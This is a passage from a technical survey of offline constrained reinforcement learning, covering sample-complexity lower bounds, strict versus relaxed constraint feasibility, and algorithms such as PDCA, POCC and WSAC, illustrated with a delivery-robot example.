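where R(ψ) is the best reward under cap ψ and 2ψ is at most C*. Going from 5 to 10 gains the robot 0.0045, so at most 3 × 0.0045 = 0.0135 remains. The true remainder is 0.009. With a small enough tolerance, the search continues to 40, where the gain is zero. Theorem 6.2 guarantees that the final cap is at most 4C* and that the policy is safe even if the search stops early. Only the reward guarantee weakens then, by a factor of C*/ψ.

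### Problems that the data cannot tell apart

Theorem 5.1 shows that no algorithm can improve how the amount of data needed depends on M and C*. Its proof constructs a large family of problems that an algorithm cannot tell apart using a log of a given size.

Each problem consists of many copies of a small decision. A default action leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of +1 per step or one that gives −1. The learner can also choose among K gambles. A good gamble leads to the +1 state with probability (1 + b)/2, and a bad one with probability (1 − b)/2. Every gamble has a companion action that is slightly worse than the default. The constraints require the learner to choose each companion action at least as often as its gamble, but with probability at most 1/(4K).

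A good gamble gains more than its companion loses, so the best policy uses every good gamble up to the limit and no bad ones. One good gamble per copy would be enough if there were no constraints, but the constraints require the learner to classify every gamble, so M depends on the number of constraints.

With b = 0.1, good gambles succeed 55 per cent of the time and bad ones 45 per cent, and classifying a gamble with 95 per cent confidence takes about 270 records of it. With b = 0.01, it takes about 27,000. The number of records needed grows as 1/b², while the reward at stake shrinks in proportion to b, which explains the factor 1/ε². Most of the log can also come from a useless state, and the higher C* is, the fewer records concern the gambles.

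For G gambles in total, the proof selects at least e^{G/8} problems, any two of which disagree on at least a quarter of the gambles. It sets b just low enough that n records cannot separate them. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, then implies that every algorithm misclassifies a fixed fraction of the gambles in at least one problem. The algorithm must either lose reward or break the constraints by a constant amount. To keep violations small and come within ε of the best reward, it needs a number of records of at least order

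MC*/((1 − γ)³ε²).

DPDL's data requirement depends on M, C* and ε in the same way. It is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), the gap that Chen and colleagues report, and by another factor of 1/φ², which they treat as a constant.

### Why zero violation needs slack

Theorem 5.2 uses a similar construction without any reward. In each of many states, the learner chooses between two actions. The first leads equally often to a state with costs below the permitted average and to a state with costs above it by the same amount. The second leads to the costlier state slightly more often. The threshold equals the cost of choosing the first action in every state, so only that policy meets it.

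Any mistake now causes a violation, and a margin cannot help because no policy meets a tighter limit. For every algorithm and every number of records n, there is a problem of this kind whose expected violation is at least of order

min{ 1/(1 − γ), √(SC/((1 − γ)³n)) },

where C is an upper bound on the concentrability coefficient. Four times as much data halves the second expression but never makes it zero. The hard problem changes with n, since a larger log requires a smaller difference between the actions. The theorem does not rule out a small violation, only a general guarantee of none.

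### Relaxed and strict feasibility

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) draws the same distinction outside the offline setting. The policy may exceed the threshold by ε under relaxed feasibility, but not at all under strict feasibility. In both cases, the reward must be within ε of the best. The learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state-action pair. It draws the same number of samples for every pair, so coverage is never a problem.

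The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and solves the resulting problem with an adjusted threshold. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the threshold by 3ε/8 and needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, as many as for a problem without constraints. This bound does not depend on ζ because loosening the threshold creates slack. For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the threshold by an amount proportional to (1 − γ)ζε and needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples. The strict bound is 1/φ² times the relaxed one, or 2,500 times for the robot.

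Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for strict feasibility. An error of (1 − γ)ζε in the estimated cost can make the optimal policy appear to break the limit, and a learner that avoids that policy can lose ε of reward. The learner must therefore estimate costs to that finer accuracy, and the number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of that accuracy. Unlike DPDL, their learner does not need to know the slack in advance, since it can use extra samples to estimate the slack to within a factor of two.

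*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) obtains the strict rate from the relaxed one by shrinking ε by a factor proportional to (1 − γ)ζ and tightening the threshold. The same change converts offline guarantees of the form J_C ≤ τ + ε into strict ones, provided their assumptions still hold under the tighter threshold. The factor 1/(ζ²ε²) also appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which replaces discounted totals with long-run averages. Both papers use a simulator rather than an offline dataset.

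*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extended the results to another setting that is not offline either, in which the learner explores by acting in the real environment for episodes of H steps. The method reverses pessimism by underestimating costs where data are scarce, so that the learner tries those actions. For strict feasibility, it also tightens the threshold by ζε/(2H). The policies it runs while learning can exceed the threshold. It returns an equal mixture of all of them, in which later policies offset the excess cost of earlier ones, so a single policy from the mixture may still violate the constraint.

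| How the learner gets data | Offline? | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | No | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples |
| Exploration (Liu and colleagues) | No | SAH³/ε² episodes | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) episodes |
| Log (DPDL) | Yes | Not studied | MC*/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²) records |

The table omits constants and logarithms, and its last row is DPDL's requirement with φ replaced by (1 − γ)ζ.

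The lower bound for learning with a simulator under strict feasibility also applies to offline learning. A learner with a simulator can create a log by sampling state-action pairs uniformly at random, so an offline algorithm that needed fewer records than the bound on every such log would violate it. No offline algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ζ² in general. When costs are non-negative, ζ is at most the threshold τ, so the factor is large when τ is small.

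## 2023: weaker assumptions on the function class

DPDL applies to tabular problems and PEDI to problems with known features. For general function classes such as neural networks, the main guarantee before 2023 was a 2019 theorem by Le and colleagues, which assumes Bellman completeness. Hong and colleagues replaced completeness with a condition on the density ratio of one optimal policy. Their Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm (PDCA) still needs full coverage because of how it sets the Lagrange multipliers on the constraint costs.

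### How a larger class can break an estimate

A function class that contains only the delivery robot's true Q-function for reward and the zero function is realizable but not complete, and fitted Q evaluation can fail on it. If the method starts from the zero function, its first labels are the immediate rewards, which are 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. On the cautious controller's log, the mean squared distance from these labels is 0.081 for the zero function and 0.138 for the true Q-function. The regression therefore returns the zero function in every round, and the estimate for a policy worth 0.81 is 0 no matter how large the log is.

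Enlarging the function class further may not make it complete, because the bigger class must also represent the labels that its new members generate, as Zanette (2022) points out in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) calls completeness non-monotone for this reason. For linear classes, neither realizability for every policy nor completeness implies the other, as *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

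An alternative is to choose the function that minimizes the mean squared difference between the two sides of the value equation over the log. This would reject the zero function in the robot's corridor, where nothing is random, but it can favor a wrong function when transitions are random. Suppose a state leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 1. Ignoring discounting, its correct value is 0.5, which differs by 0.5 from the value of the next state in each record, so the correct function has a mean squared difference of 0.25. A wrong function that gives both next states the same value can have a smaller one. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem because two independent next states for each record would solve it, but a log normally has only one.

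### Two problems with the same log

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, no algorithm can succeed with full coverage and realizability alone.

The construction uses two versions of a problem with one real decision. One action has a known reward, and the other leads to a random intermediate state from a hidden set of reachable ones. From there the agent moves to state X, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or to state Y, which gives none. Other intermediate states, which no policy can reach, lead to Y or to a state Z, whose reward makes all intermediate states equal in value.

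| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of all room records that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of all room records that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of all room records that lead to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the same scale, the first action is worth 3/8. The second is worth 1/4 in version 1 and 1/2 in version 2, so the first action is better only in version 1. The log samples rooms uniformly from the whole building, so the last three rows are identical. It doesn't include the reward at Z, which would reveal the version. Full coverage still holds because no policy reaches Z, and the concentrability coefficient is 16. The function class has two members, one for each version, and contains the Q-function of every policy.

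To tell the versions apart, the learner has to see the same state in more than one record, which rarely happens when there are many states. The proof shows that with S states, any log of up to (S − 5)^{1/3}/20 records is too small. With 10^18 states, for example, 50,000 records are not enough. At γ = 0.9 and with a log this small, for every algorithm there is a problem in the family on which it loses at least 2.5 per cent of the largest possible total, on average over logs.

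If the payoffs are costs and the limit is 3/8, the second action is within the limit in version 1 and over it in version 2. Foster and colleagues note that their bound extends to policy evaluation, so the learner cannot reliably tell which version it is in.

A log full of unreachable states is unusual. A second theorem by Foster and colleagues covers data that a mixture of policies could have produced. In that case, the number of records must grow polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with either the concentrability coefficient or 1/(1 − γ). Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) went further in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* and gave the learner complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy. They showed that evaluating one fixed policy can still require a number of trajectories exponential in the episode length H, even though the concentrability coefficient grows only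 as H³.

Completeness rules out the construction but requires a larger function class. Applying version 2's value equation to version 1's function gives reachable rooms three times the value of unreachable ones. A complete class therefore needs a separate function for every possible set of reachable rooms, so ln|F| grows with the size of the building.

### A second class, for density ratios

Hong and colleagues followed work on unconstrained problems that adds another kind of knowledge. Besides the class F of value functions, the learner gets a class W of candidate density ratios. These are useful because of an identity that holds for any function f, right or wrong:

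(1 − γ)(f(s₀, π) − J(π)) = E_μ[ w^π(s, a) (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π)) ].

The left-hand side is the error in the estimated value of π at the starting state s₀, multiplied by 1 − γ. The right-hand side is an average over the data distribution μ, weighted by the policy's density ratio w^π. The differences are not squared, so random variation in the transitions averages out.

The zero function fails this test for the robot that always takes the hallway. Only the door contributes, and the policy spends 0.081 of its time there, with a difference of −1. Their product, −0.081, divided by 0.1 gives −0.81, the whole error.

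Because w^π is unknown, the learner computes the weighted average under every weight function in W and keeps the largest. If W contains w^π and that largest average is near zero, the estimate for π must be nearly right, even if F is not complete.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the required knowledge is now built into W. In the building, the density ratio of the second action is zero on every unreachable room. To include the right ratio for every form of version 2, W must contain a function for each possible choice of a quarter of the rooms. With 1,000 rooms, ln|W| is about 559, and it grows in proportion to the number of rooms. A small W works only if the designer already knows roughly which rooms matter, and Foster and colleagues warn that without such knowledge the class may have to be prohibitively large. Hong and colleagues call the assumption mild, since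 W has to contain the density ratio of only one optimal policy. Two earlier methods for unconstrained problems, PRO-RL and A-Crab, also required no more than that, while a third, MABO, required the ratios of all candidate policies. But a designer who does not know the optimal policy has no direct way to check the assumption.

### One round of PDCA

Each round scores candidate functions with two quantities, in which U stands for the reward or the constraint cost:

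E(π, f; U) = max over w in W of | average of w(s, a)(f(s, a) − U(s, a) − γf(s′, π)) |,

A(π, f) = average of f(s, π) − f(s, a).

E and A are both averages over the log. E is the weighted test just described, and A is the advantage of the policy π over the logged actions, as measured by f. Round k has four steps.

1. **Reward critic.** Choose the f_k in F that minimises 2E(π_k, f; R) + A(π_k, f). Among functions that roughly satisfy the value equation, this favours one that makes the current policy look poor compared with the log.
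2. **Cost critic.** Choose the g_k in F that minimises 2E(π_k, g; C) − A(π_k, g). The reversed sign favours a function that makes the current policy look expensive.
3. **Price.** Run a separate off-policy evaluation to get an estimate h_k of J_C(π_k). Set λ_k to the maximum B if h_k is above τ, and to 0 if it is below. With several constraints, all of B goes on the one that the policy exceeds most.
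4. **Policy update.** Give each action the score z_k = f_k + λ_k(τ − g_k), and multiply its probability by e^{ηz_k}, with η a step size. Rescaling makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

After K rounds, PDCA returns the mixture policy that gives π_1, …, π_K equal weight.

PDCA changes the policy slowly and chooses the Lagrange multipliers as a best response, the reverse of the 2019 algorithm. Step 4 can use any no-regret update, meaning one whose policies, over many rounds, score almost as well on average as the best fixed policy would have.

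The minus sign in step 2 is where pessimism enters. Suppose a goods lift never appears in the log, and F contains two cost functions that agree on everything except the lift. One makes it free of accidents and the other makes an accident certain. No record contradicts either function, so E is the same for both. If the current policy takes the lift, A is larger for the second function, and subtracting A selects it. Adding A would select the accident-free lift. (The printed pseudocode does add A in the cost critic. The defining equation, the proof and the practical version of the algorithm all subtract it.)

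### The main theorem and two variants

Theorem 1 assumes Slater's condition with a known φ, realizable Q-functions for the reward and every cost under every candidate policy, and a W that contains the density ratio of an optimal policy. It also assumes full coverage: for every candidate policy, the root mean square of the density ratio is at most C₂. With B = 1 + 1/φ and enough rounds, PDCA's policy satisfies

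J_C(π̂) ≤ τ + O(ε) and J_R(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*) − O(ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ, given a number of records of order

C₂² ln(m|F||Π||W|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²),

where m is the number of constraints and |Π| the number of candidate policies.

For the robot, the policy that always takes the shortcut has the worst coverage. Its largest density ratio is 100, but C₂² is only about 11 because few records have a ratio that large. With γ = 0.9, φ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 10^11 records, ignoring the constant and the logarithmic factor. Hong and colleagues report that their bound improves on the 2019 theorem by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million at γ = 0.9. But their bound also includes a factor of 1/φ², which the older one lacks. That factor is 2,500 here, so it reduces the improvement to a factor of 400. The error also depends on the largest weight in W, through a smaller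 term that the printed sample size omits.

The proof also needs W to contain the constant weight 1, so that the plain average over the log is among the tests, but the assumptions do not state this. Adding that one function closes the gap and barely enlarges W.

**Exact feasibility.** Theorem 3 removes the violation by lowering the target, as DPDL does. The margin is φε up to a constant, which is 0.0002 for the robot at ε = 0.01. The required number of records is of the same order as before. However, W must also contain the density ratio of a safer policy, one that is optimal under a substantially tighter threshold, because the proof mixes a little of that policy into π* and the guarantee compares the algorithm's output only with policies whose density ratios W can represent.

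**A misspecified W.** If W lacks the density ratio of the optimal policy, PDCA can still compete with any policy π_c that meets the threshold and whose ratio W does contain. This result, Theorem 2, does not need Slater's condition, but the number of records grows as 1/ε⁴. Without known slack there is no bound on λ*, so the only limit on the violation comes from the fact that no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ):

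violation ≤ ξ/B + 1/(B(1 − γ)),

where ξ is again the error of the near saddle point. Bringing the second term down to ε takes B = 1/((1 − γ)ε). An estimation error counts B times in the Lagrangian, so it must shrink in proportion to ε², and that takes 1/ε⁴ records. Halving ε then requires sixteen times the data instead of four.

The cost guarantee therefore holds for a poor W, as long as W represents at least one policy that meets the threshold. However, even the best policy that W can represent may then have a low reward. All three theorems assume more of F, namely that it contains the true cost functions.

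The programs that Hong and colleagues ran differ from the algorithm they analysed. Steps 1 and 2 are min-max problems, which Ko and colleagues describe as intractable in general. To simplify them in the experiments, Hong and colleagues let W contain every function between 0 and a constant C_∞. E then becomes C_∞ times the average of the positive differences or of the negative ones, whichever is larger. Differences of opposite sign no longer cancel, so the double-sampling problem returns. In the earlier example with next states worth 0 and 1, the correct function scores 0.25 C_∞ instead of zero. The benchmark scores, which a later section covers, therefore provide little evidence about the theorem.

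### Why the price needs accuracy in both directions

Only step 3 requires good coverage of every intermediate policy, and Hong and colleagues explain why in a remark. The policy update needs an estimate of how much more π_k costs than π*. Overestimating π_k's cost is harmless there, and the error in the comparison depends on coverage of π*. The Lagrange multiplier depends instead on whether J_C(π_k) is above or below τ.

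Suppose an intermediate policy takes the robot past the stairwell in 18 per cent of jobs, with τ = 0.2 and B = 51. If the evaluation estimates the policy's cost at 0.25, PDCA sets the Lagrange multiplier to 51 when it should be 0. That round adds 51 × 0.02 = 1.02 to the saddle-point error, more than the robot can earn in a job. If the true cost is 0.22 and the estimate is 0.15, PDCA sets the multiplier to 0 when it should be 51, which also adds 1.02. The first mistake weakens the reward guarantee, and the second weakens the cost guarantee. To keep each round's contribution below 0.05, the estimates need to be accurate to about 0.001.

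The cost critic can't be used to set the Lagrange multiplier, because it errs only by overestimating. Combining its definition with the paper's decomposition of performance differences shows that, up to sampling error, g_k(s₀, π_k) is never below the true J_C(π_k), even where the log has no data on π_k. Setting the multiplier from this estimate would protect the threshold, but it could also penalize policies that incur no cost. For a policy that takes an unlogged lift, for example, the estimate could be near the maximum while the true cost was zero. PDCA's proof can't account for the resulting loss. Hong and colleagues left combining pessimistic cost estimates with a different rule for setting the multiplier to future work, and guarantees under partial coverage followed from 2024.

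Coverage alone does not guarantee an accurate h_k either, so the theorem assumes an evaluation oracle, a subroutine whose error shrinks as 1/√n for any realizable F and any covered policy. The results of Foster and colleagues and of Jia and colleagues show that no such subroutine exists in general. Hong and colleagues cite Zanette's method as an example, but its error carries an extra factor of 1/(1 − β). Here β is the largest fraction of a function's error in the value equation that the class cannot represent, not Le and colleagues' concentrability coefficient. It is 0 for a complete class and at most 1. At β = 0.7 the factor is about 3.3, so reaching the same accuracy takes about eleven times as many records. At β = 1, which is the value for the robot's two-function class, there is no guarantee.

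PDCA does not strictly require completeness, but the step that decides whether a policy is over the limit still partly depends on it. In a later comparison, Ko and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the PDCA paper, list PDCA as needing W to contain the density ratio of every candidate policy, not only the optimal one. With that stronger assumption, the weighted test could evaluate each π_k directly and β would not matter.

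### Penalties for each state-action pair

PEDI did not need accurate estimates for its intermediate policies, because its planner and its Lagrange multiplier update both use the penalised costs. An overestimate for π_k therefore does not make them conflict. The penalties have to be small only on the states and actions that π* visits.

The method needs a separate error bar for each state-action pair. In linear problems, the penalty formula for known features provides one, even for a pair that does not appear in the log. Jin and colleagues verified that their penalty is valid for such problems, and *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same formula.

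A neural network has no comparable formula. Two networks can fit the log equally well while their predictions about the lift differ by any amount. A penalty large enough to cover every such difference may be the maximum cost nearly everywhere, which is valid but useless. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) notes that penalties of this kind fail to provide guarantees under the usual assumptions for general function classes. Its method applies pessimism only at the starting state, by taking the worst value among all functions consistent with the value equation. PDCA's critics are similar in that they give one pessimistic number for a whole policy and don't show where the uncertainty lies.

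Without such a map, PDCA must instead assume full coverage. According to *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this essentially means having data on nearly all state-action pairs.

### A confident estimate from the wrong class

All of this assumes that F contains the true cost functions. Suppose instead that the designer left the weather out of the robot's features, so every function in F gives the shortcut the same risk on wet and dry days. The log has 1,000 trips by the shortcut, with one fall in 990 dry trips and five in 10 wet trips. The best-fitting function in F gives the shortcut a risk of 0.6 per cent. If a new policy takes the shortcut on every job, and one job in five is on a wet day, its true risk is about 10 per cent.

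More data of the same kind does not correct the estimate. With a million trips in the same proportions, the estimate is still 0.6 per cent, but a 95 per cent error bar from Hoeffding's inequality shrinks from 4.3 percentage points to 0.14, which makes the wrong claim look more certain. The margin in Theorem 3 does not protect against this, because it matches the sampling error and shrinks with it.

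Even a small mismatch between the function class and its labels can matter. In the standard bound that Zanette quotes, a mismatch of size d can add as much as √C d/(1 − γ) to the error of an estimated value, where C is the concentrability coefficient. With C = 11, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, that is 0.33, which is more than the robot's allowance of 0.2.

In the weather example, splitting the log into wet and dry trips would reveal the problem, but when the state is a camera image, nobody knows which split to try. A general check is hard to construct because, as Zanette points out, without completeness the log does not allow an accurate estimate of how badly a function violates the value equation. The weighted test can sometimes serve as a check. If W contained the new policy's density ratio, about 20 on wet trips and 0.8 on dry ones, the best-fitting function would show a weighted error of 9.5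 percentage points. But W usually comes from the same designer and the same features as F, and if W ignores the weather, the 0.6 per cent estimate would pass the test.

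## 2024 to 2026: guarantees when the data cover only a good policy

PDCA evaluates every intermediate policy to set its multiplier, so the log must cover all of them, including the bad ones it later abandons. *Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) calls full coverage unacceptable for safety work, because the log would have to contain every hazard that any dangerous policy could reach. From 2024, several methods removed this requirement by optimising over visit frequencies, as DPDL had done in the tabular setting. They measure constraint costs on a reweighted version of the log and never estimate the cost of an uncovered policy.

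### Two copies of the occupancy measure

The linear program for a constrained problem has one unknown, the occupancy measure. Two of the newer methods split it into two copies. The first copy, x, is a reweighting of the log, so it can only assign visits where there are records. The second, ν, describes what a policy π would do with the traffic that x sends into each state:

ν(s, a) = π(a | s) [ (1 − γ) d_0(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) ].

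If the two copies agree, x satisfies the flow equations and is the occupancy measure of π. A multiplier Q(s, a) for each state-action pair charges for any disagreement. With reward alone, the Lagrangian is

L(x, π, Q) = Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) + Σ Q(s, a) [ ν(s, a) − x(s, a) ].

The algorithm chooses x and π to make L large and Q to make it small. Two identities explain why this works:

- If x is the occupancy measure of π, then L = (1 − γ) J_R(π) for every Q.
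- If Q is the true Q-function of π, then L = (1 − γ) J_R(π) for every x.

Applying the first identity to the optimal policy π*, with occupancy measure d*, and the second to the policy π_t of round t gives

(1 − γ) [ J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t) ] = L(d*, π*, Q_t) − L(x_t, π_t, Q^{π_t}).

The right-hand side is small on average if the choices of x, π and Q all have low regret. It does not contain the occupancy measure of π_t, so the log need not cover the states that π_t visits. The log does have to cover d*, because x must be able to match d*.

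Suppose π_t sends half of the delivery robot's jobs into a goods lift that never appears in the log. At γ = 0.9, ν(fork, lift) is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while x(fork, lift) is 0. L contains the term 0.05 × Q(fork, lift) with nothing to offset it, so minimising L pushes Q(fork, lift) down to the lowest value the function class allows. The next policy update moves jobs away from the lift, so the game produces pessimism without explicit error bars.

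A constraint adds the term λ[(1 − γ)τ − Σ x(s, a) C(s, a)] to L. The multiplier λ depends on the cost of the reweighted log, which the learner can compute, instead of on J_C(π_t), which PDCA had to estimate. In the round with the lift, λ may be zero even though π_t wrecks robots, because x contains no lift trips. The guarantee still holds because the low value of Q already counts against the lift.

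### A linear algorithm with three players

Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, developed an efficient algorithm based on this game. The designer describes each state-action pair by a vector h(s, a) of D features. The reward and costs must be weighted sums of these features with known weights, and each transition probability must be a weighted sum with unknown weights that depend on the next state. Every policy's Q-function is then linear in the features, so a linear function class satisfies both realizability and completeness.

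The algorithm has three players, one for each variable. Each round makes these updates:

1. **Value.** Choose the linear function Q that makes the estimated L smallest.
2. **Occupancy.** Update x with a no-regret method such as projected gradient ascent.
3. **Policy.** Multiply the probability of each action by e^{αQ(s, a)}, where α is a step size, and rescale.

The constrained version adds a fourth player, which sets the Lagrange multipliers. It assigns their entire allowed total to the constraint that x violates most, or sets them all to zero if x violates none. The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which contradicts the paper's Lagrangian and would assign the total to a constraint that x satisfies. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the mixture of all T policies.

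The earlier *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) uses a similar game without constraints. Its algorithm runs an inner loop of value updates for every occupancy update, and each update uses fresh records, so the data requirement grows as 1/ε⁴. Hong and Tewari reduce this to 1/ε² by reusing the whole log in every round. Each round's choices then depend on the same records, so the estimates of L must be accurate for all possible choices at once.

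To achieve this, they restrict x. In the linear setting x is an average feature vector, and the algorithm considers only vectors of the form

x = (1/n) Σ c_k h(s_k, a_k), with every weight c_k between −C* and C*,

where C* is the concentrability coefficient of the optimal policy. Record k also contains a sampled next state, so applying the same weights to the next states gives an estimate of where the traffic in x goes next.

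There are n weights, one per record, which is too many to control at once. But the feature vectors have only D coordinates, so by a known result from linear algebra, every logged feature vector is a linear combination of the vectors from at most D records, with coefficients between −2 and 2. The algorithm moves all the weight onto those records without changing x, which leaves at most D free weights.

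The optimal policy's average feature vector may lie outside the restricted set. Hong and Tewari give an example with one state and two actions that have unrelated features. The behaviour policy is optimal and takes the first action with a small probability p. If the log has 1,000 records and p is below 0.0007, the first action is missing from the log at least half the time, and no reweighting can recover it. However, an action this rare contributes very little to the average. In general, some vector in the restricted set is within about C*√(ln(D/δ)/n) of the optimal one. The proof uses coverage only to establish this bound.

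### Coverage in feature space

Hong and Tewari also prove their result with coverage defined through features. Let x* be the optimal policy's average feature vector, and let Λ be the average of hhᵀ over the data distribution. Feature coverage requires x* to lie in the directions that the data span, and

x*ᵀ (Λ†)² x* ≤ C*,

where Λ† is the inverse of Λ in those directions. In a table, where each pair has its own feature, the left-hand side is the sum of the squared density ratios. For the robot's best permitted policy it is about 403, almost all of it from the ratio of 20 on the shortcut.

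The 2023 paper used a weaker condition, with Λ† in place of (Λ†)². In the tabular case, the resulting quantity is the mean square of the density ratio, about 1.4 for the robot. But the paper's algorithm requires the learner to know Λ, and Hong and Tewari leave open whether the weaker condition is enough for the 1/ε² rate. Their own bound under feature coverage could be improved somewhat, because the proof allows weights up to C* but only requires weights up to √C*, about 20 for the robot.

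Feature coverage can hold even where density ratios are infinite. If the lift's feature vector is a combination of the logged routes' feature vectors, records from those routes cover the lift. The guarantee then depends on the linear model being exactly correct for the lift, even though no robot has used it.

### The theorem with constraints

Theorem 9 assumes Slater's condition with a known φ and sets the price budget to B = 1 + 1/φ. In unnormalised units, and with each constraint written as a cap on a cost, the mixture policy satisfies

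J_C(π̂) ≤ τ + ε and J_R(π̂) ≥ J_R(π*) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, given a number of records of order

(C*)² D³ / ((1 − γ)⁴ φ² ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. For the robot with five features, C* = 20, φ = 0.02, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is about 5 × 10¹⁴ records. PDCA's formula gives about 10¹¹ for the same robot, because the robot's original log covers every policy, and PDCA pays for coverage with a mean square of 11 instead of 20² = 400. The linear algorithm also has the factor D³. If the building has an unlogged lift that the best permitted policy does not use, PDCA's requirement becomes infinite, whereas a sixth feature less than doubles the other.

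A variant removes the violation by tightening the threshold by φε, in normalised units, and raising the bound on the Lagrange multipliers to 4/φ. It needs the same order of records, but the log must now cover both π* and the policy that is optimal when the threshold is tightened by the full slack φ. For the robot, this second policy always takes the hallway, which the log covers well. If the lift were the only route with any slack, a log without lift trips could support the guarantee that allows a violation of ε, but not the guarantee of zero violation.

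The user has to know C*. As with DPDL's cap, setting it too low excludes π*, and the constraint violation can then grow by as much as the reward lost.

### Searching over density ratios

Zhang and colleagues do without linear features and allow more general objectives. They minimise f(d) subject to g(d) ≤ τ, where d is the occupancy measure and f and g are convex functions. Both functions are linear in an ordinary constrained problem. In another of their examples, a learner imitates an expert by matching its occupancy measure, while limiting the discounted share of time spent in each unsafe state. Such an objective is not a sum of rewards over time, so the value equation does not apply to it.

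Their algorithm, POCC, searches a convex class W of density ratios w. It solves a version of the problem in which the empirical data distribution μ_D replaces the true one:

minimise f(μ_D w) subject to ‖flow error of w‖₁ ≤ ζ and g(μ_D w) ≤ τ + κ.

The first tolerance, ζ, allows w to break the flow equations slightly. The second, κ, loosens the safety limit, whereas DPDL's margin tightens it. Both tolerances shrink in proportion to 1/√n but are large enough that sampling noise is unlikely to exclude the true optimal ratio. POCC takes K gradient steps on w and on the two multipliers, averages the values of w, and converts the average into a policy. It produces only this one policy, so it has no intermediate policies to evaluate.

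Their Theorem 1 bounds the violation by

6 L_g B_w √(2 ln(2|W||X|/δ)) / ((1 − γ)√n) + υ/√K,

with probability at least 1 − 8δ. L_g limits how quickly g can change, B_w is the largest allowed weight, υ does not depend on n, and X is a second function class. The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from the conversion to a policy, since an imbalance in the flow at one step affects all the later ones.

Zhang and colleagues report that this improves on PDCA by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), but only because their f and g act on a normalised occupancy measure, while PDCA's bound is for unnormalised totals. In the same units, both errors shrink as 1/((1 − γ)²√n), and Hong and Tewari (2025, later revised with Ko) list the same data requirement for both. The advance over PDCA is that the log only has to cover the optimal policy.

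This requires a strong assumption about the class X. For each w in W, X must contain a function that gives the sign of the flow error in every state. Multiplying each error by its sign turns the sum of absolute errors into a linear expression that the designer can estimate from the log. But the errors depend on the unknown transition rule, so the designer cannot check that X contains the right signs. Including every pattern of signs on S states would ensure this, but then ln|X| would be S ln 2, and the data requirement would grow with the number of states.

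### Turning weights into a policy

POCC's last step uses the formula

π(a | s) = w(s, a) π_μ(a | s) / Σ_{a′} w(s, a′) π_μ(a′ | s),

where π_μ is the behaviour policy. For the robot, the correct density ratios at the fork are 20 for the shortcut and 0.81 for the hallway, and the cautious controller took the shortcut 1 per cent of the time. The formula gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), the correct share of 20 per cent.

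The behaviour policy is usually unknown, however, so the learner has to estimate it from the log. A log of 100 jobs should contain one pass by the stairwell on average, but about 18 per cent of such logs contain two. The learner would then estimate the controller's rate at 2 per cent and, even with the correct density ratios, extract a policy that takes the shortcut in 34 per cent of jobs, which is above the 20 per cent threshold.

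When the states are camera images, the estimate can fail completely. No image appears twice, so the empirical behaviour policy gives probability 1 to the one action recorded for each image. For any positive w, the formula then returns the logged action for each recorded image and nothing useful for new images, so the optimisation has no effect on the extracted policy. A separate model of the behaviour policy would help, but it requires another function class that contains the true behaviour policy.

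### Competing with a reference policy

The 2024 paper *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Wei and colleagues, avoids both the Lagrange multiplier update and the extraction step. Its method, WSAC, compares the learned policy with a user-chosen reference policy. An actor updates the policy against two critics, one for reward and one for cost. As in PDCA, the critics are fitted to make the current policy look poor while keeping their weighted errors in the value equation small. WSAC penalizes excess cost at a fixed rate, so it does not need to check in each round whether the current policy is over the limit.

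The guarantee is also relative to the reference policy. The learned policy earns at least as much reward and incurs no more cost than the reference policy, up to errors that shrink as 1/√n. The log has to cover only the reference policy, which it does automatically if that is the behaviour policy. A bound on J_C follows only if the reference policy meets the threshold, so an operator whose log comes from an unsafe controller would need a different reference policy.

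Because the penalty rate B is fixed, a policy can exceed the cost limit by up to 1/(B(1 − γ)) and still gain enough reward to offset the penalty, as in PDCA without Slater's condition. At γ = 0.9 and B = 100, this maximum excess is 0.1.

### False saddle points

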